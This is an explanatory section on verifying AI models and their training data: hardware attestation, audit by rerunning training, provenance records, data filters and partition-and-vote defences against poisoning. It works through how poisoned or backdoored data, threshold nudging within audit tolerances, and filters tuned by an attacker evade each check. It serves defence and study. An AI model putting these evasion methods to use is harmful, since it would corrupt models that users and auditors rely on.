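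### Hardware that reports what it is running

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't hash the provider's files. *Confidential computing* offers an alternative. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes it as protecting data while a computer is using it, as well as when storing or sending it. The processor sets aside an area of memory, called a *trusted execution environment*, that even the operating system can't access. ARM, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make hardware with this feature, and the big cloud companies rent it out.

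Such hardware can also produce an *attestation*. The chip hashes the code and weights as it loads them, then signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into it. The customer sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in what it signs, so the provider can't reuse an old attestation. A customer who receives a valid attestation knows which code and weights the chip loaded without taking the provider's word for it.

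The hash alone is no use to a customer who has never seen the weights. But an independent auditor could test a closed model and publish the hash of what it tested, so that customers could check that they were getting the same model. This would address Ottenheimer's complaint about silent changes and would have exposed the resellers in Zhang and colleagues' study who seemed to supply a different model from the one they advertised.

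An attestation covers only what the chip measures. If the provider adds the system prompt outside the protected area, a change like the one to Grok's prompt wouldn't show up. A hash taken at loading also misses a bit that flips in memory afterwards, unless the hardware keeps checking. Mo and colleagues mention an attack that made a model less accurate just by interfering with the order in which a computer ran parallel parts of the program. The operating system often still controls that order. They also see the protected area's limited resources as an obstacle to using it for machine learning.

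Training inside such hardware would make the links in a bill of materials much stronger, because the chip rather than the developer would sign the statement that this program turned this data into these weights. But for a large model, thousands of chips would have to take part, and the statement would still be true if the data were poisoned.

### Repeating the training

Without such hardware, an auditor can test the developer's account by rerunning segments of training between checkpoints, as Choi and colleagues propose. If the result of a rerun agrees with the next checkpoint, that is evidence that the stated data and code produced the change in weights over that segment.

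Suppose a developer has saved checkpoints for 1,000 training intervals, and the auditor reruns 20 intervals chosen at random, using about 2% of the original compute. If the developer's account is false for 100 intervals, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If it is false for a single interval, the chance is 2%. Liu and Tsai show that, in general, keeping the same chance of catching *m* altered units among *N* requires a number of checks proportional to *N*/*m*. Editing the weights by hand takes only one interval, so random checks are poor at finding it. The auditor can improve the odds by first looking through all the checkpoints for unusually large changes, which requires no retraining.

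Rounding differences make the results of honest runs diverge, so the auditor also has to allow some discrepancy, which a dishonest developer can exploit. If the spam filter's auditor accepts a discrepancy of 0.02 in each interval, a developer can raise the threshold by 0.02 in 75 successive intervals, moving it from 5 to 6.5 without failing any check. Comparing a long stretch at once would expose the change, but would take more computation and require a larger allowance.

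Developers could remove most of this uncertainty with software that makes training exactly repeatable, like the software Ma and colleagues used to study faulty chips. An exact match leaves no room for nudging. But getting one generally requires the auditor to use the same kind of hardware and software as the developer, and software that guarantees identical results may be slower.

flyingpenguin compares retraining with a known answer to Thompson's sabotaged compiler, in which an engineer uses a second, independent compiler to check the first. The comparison fits tampered training code but not poisoned data, as the reruns of the spam filter showed.

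### Where data came from and what the filter removed

A source record for training data lists who supplied each item, when they supplied it, and its hash at that time. If the supplier signed the record, the developer can prove where the item came from. With these records, a developer can leave out sources that anyone can edit or, if a contractor turns out to be dishonest, remove everything that contractor wrote. They don't show that the supplier was right or well-meaning.

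Filters are meant to check content. A filter applies a test to each item and discards those that fail, so it proves only that the remaining items passed that test. False alarms do less harm in filters than in scanners for finished models. The largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments would contain roughly 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of those were poisoned, a filter that caught 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly discarded 1% of the rest would leave only two or three poisoned documents. It would also discard 2.6 million good ones, which the developer would hardly miss.

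The attacker would have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 through the filter. This assumes the attacker doesn't know the filter. An attacker with a copy of it can keep rewriting one document until it passes, then produce more like it. Filters that check items one at a time also can't detect the data described earlier that does harm only in combination, or that looks harmless to any reader.

The filter itself needs protecting, because it is often a learned model whose weights and training data somebody could tamper with. A corrupted filter can do damage even if every example it keeps is genuine and correctly labeled. The original six examples had legitimate scores of 1, 2 and 3 and spam scores of 7, 8 and 9. If the filter discards 1, 2, 7 and 8, only 3 and 9 are left, and the threshold moves to 6. The spammer's message, which scores 6, is then no longer above the threshold and gets through.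 To find this fault, an investigator would need the filter's own hash and a record of what it discarded.

### Fifty models and a vote

Unlike data filters, the partition-and-vote defence that Vassilev and colleagues describe guarantees that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction. Suppose a developer trains 50 models on separate parts of the data, and the models vote 35 to 15 that a message is spam. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote, so nine would still leave a majority of at least 26 to 24. Ten could produce a 25–25 tie, and the result would then depend on the developer's tie-breaking rule.

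The guarantee depends on how the developer assigns examples to parts. If the developer assigned them in order, one extra example at the front would shift all the others and could affect every model. Each example's part therefore has to depend on that example alone, for instance on its hash. Altering an existing example then counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. So the guarantee for the same vote covers nine added examples but only four altered ones.

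Splitting the data this way leaves far too little to train each language model well. If an attacker can add 250 documents, the vote needs at least 501 models, even if they would all agree without the attack, so that the 251 unaffected models outnumber the 250 the attacker could change. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 501 parts gives each model about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that supports a model with about 26 million parameters, while the undivided data would support 13 billion. Fine-tuning 501 copies of one good base model would avoid this problem, but a backdoor in the base model could then change every vote.

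Voting also works better for questions with a few fixed answers than for essays or computer programs. The models could vote on each token, but all 501 would have to run for every token. A guarantee for one token gives little assurance about a whole program, where a single changed token can introduce a security hole.

### Which safeguard catches which kind of tampering?

In the table, "other specification" means everything apart from the weights that determines how the model behaves, such as its code and system prompt.

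| Safeguard | Training data | Weights | Other specification | Run-time data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | No: the signature comes after training | Yes, for changes after signing | Only files in the signed package | No: it arrives later |
| Signed links (TAIBOM) | Changes after signing, but not poison already present | Yes, for changes after signing | Yes, for the components it lists | No: the records describe how the model was made |
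| Attested hardware | Only a swapped dataset, if training also ran on such hardware | Yes, at loading | Only what the chip measures | No: the chip processes whatever it receives |
| Repeated training | A false account of the data, but not poison in the stated data | Yes, if the change exceeds the allowance | Training code, if the auditor uses a clean copy | No: training is over |
| Data filter | Items that look bad one at a time | No: it never sees them | No: it never sees it | Only if the developer also filters inputs |
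| Partition and vote | Yes, up to a fixed number of examples | No: an attacker could edit many of the models | No: an attacker could change how the code counts votes | No: one input can fool most of the models |

If the spammer overwrote the mail administrator's threshold with 6.5, checking the model against a hash recorded the day training finished would have revealed the change, as would retraining. A data filter would not have, because nothing was wrong with the training examples.

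If the spammer added three mislabeled messages to the training data, the signature is still valid, the provenance records are consistent, and retraining gives the same threshold. None of these checks detects the attack, but a data filter can. A rule that discards any "legitimate" example scoring above 6 would remove all three messages and bring the threshold back to 5. It would also discard a real message from a friend who had won the lottery, making the spam filter a little too strict with similar mail.

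If the code that runs the filter adds 1.5 to the threshold, both the examples and the weights are fine, and the administrator needs a signed record or an attestation that covers the code. If the spammer only reworded the message until it scored 4, the filter would correctly pass every check on the model, and only a closer look at the incoming message could help.

### Official guidance and what publishers do

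Government advice relies heavily on hashes, signatures and records. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, check hashes when storing or moving data, and sign each trusted revision. It also treats poisoned data as a separate risk, including poisoning through expired domain names, which Carlini and colleagues investigated.

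In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI through *overlays*, which select controls from the catalogue and adjust them for a particular use. The proposal covers generative and predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers of AI systems. Controls from ordinary software should work well for hashing and access rights, but less well for judging what a model will learn from a dataset.

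Practice is uneven. NVIDIA signs models it distributes through its NGC catalogue. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of quantised GGUF models on Hugging Face, and 198 contained usable files. They checked records of how each file was made, so their census doesn't show how many files were signed.

An outsider could obtain the source material for 148 of the 198. For nineteen, the publisher stated which release of the quantising software it had used. None of the 61 publishers recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings that an exact reconstruction may depend on. They are only partly to blame, because the GGUF format has no field for that information.
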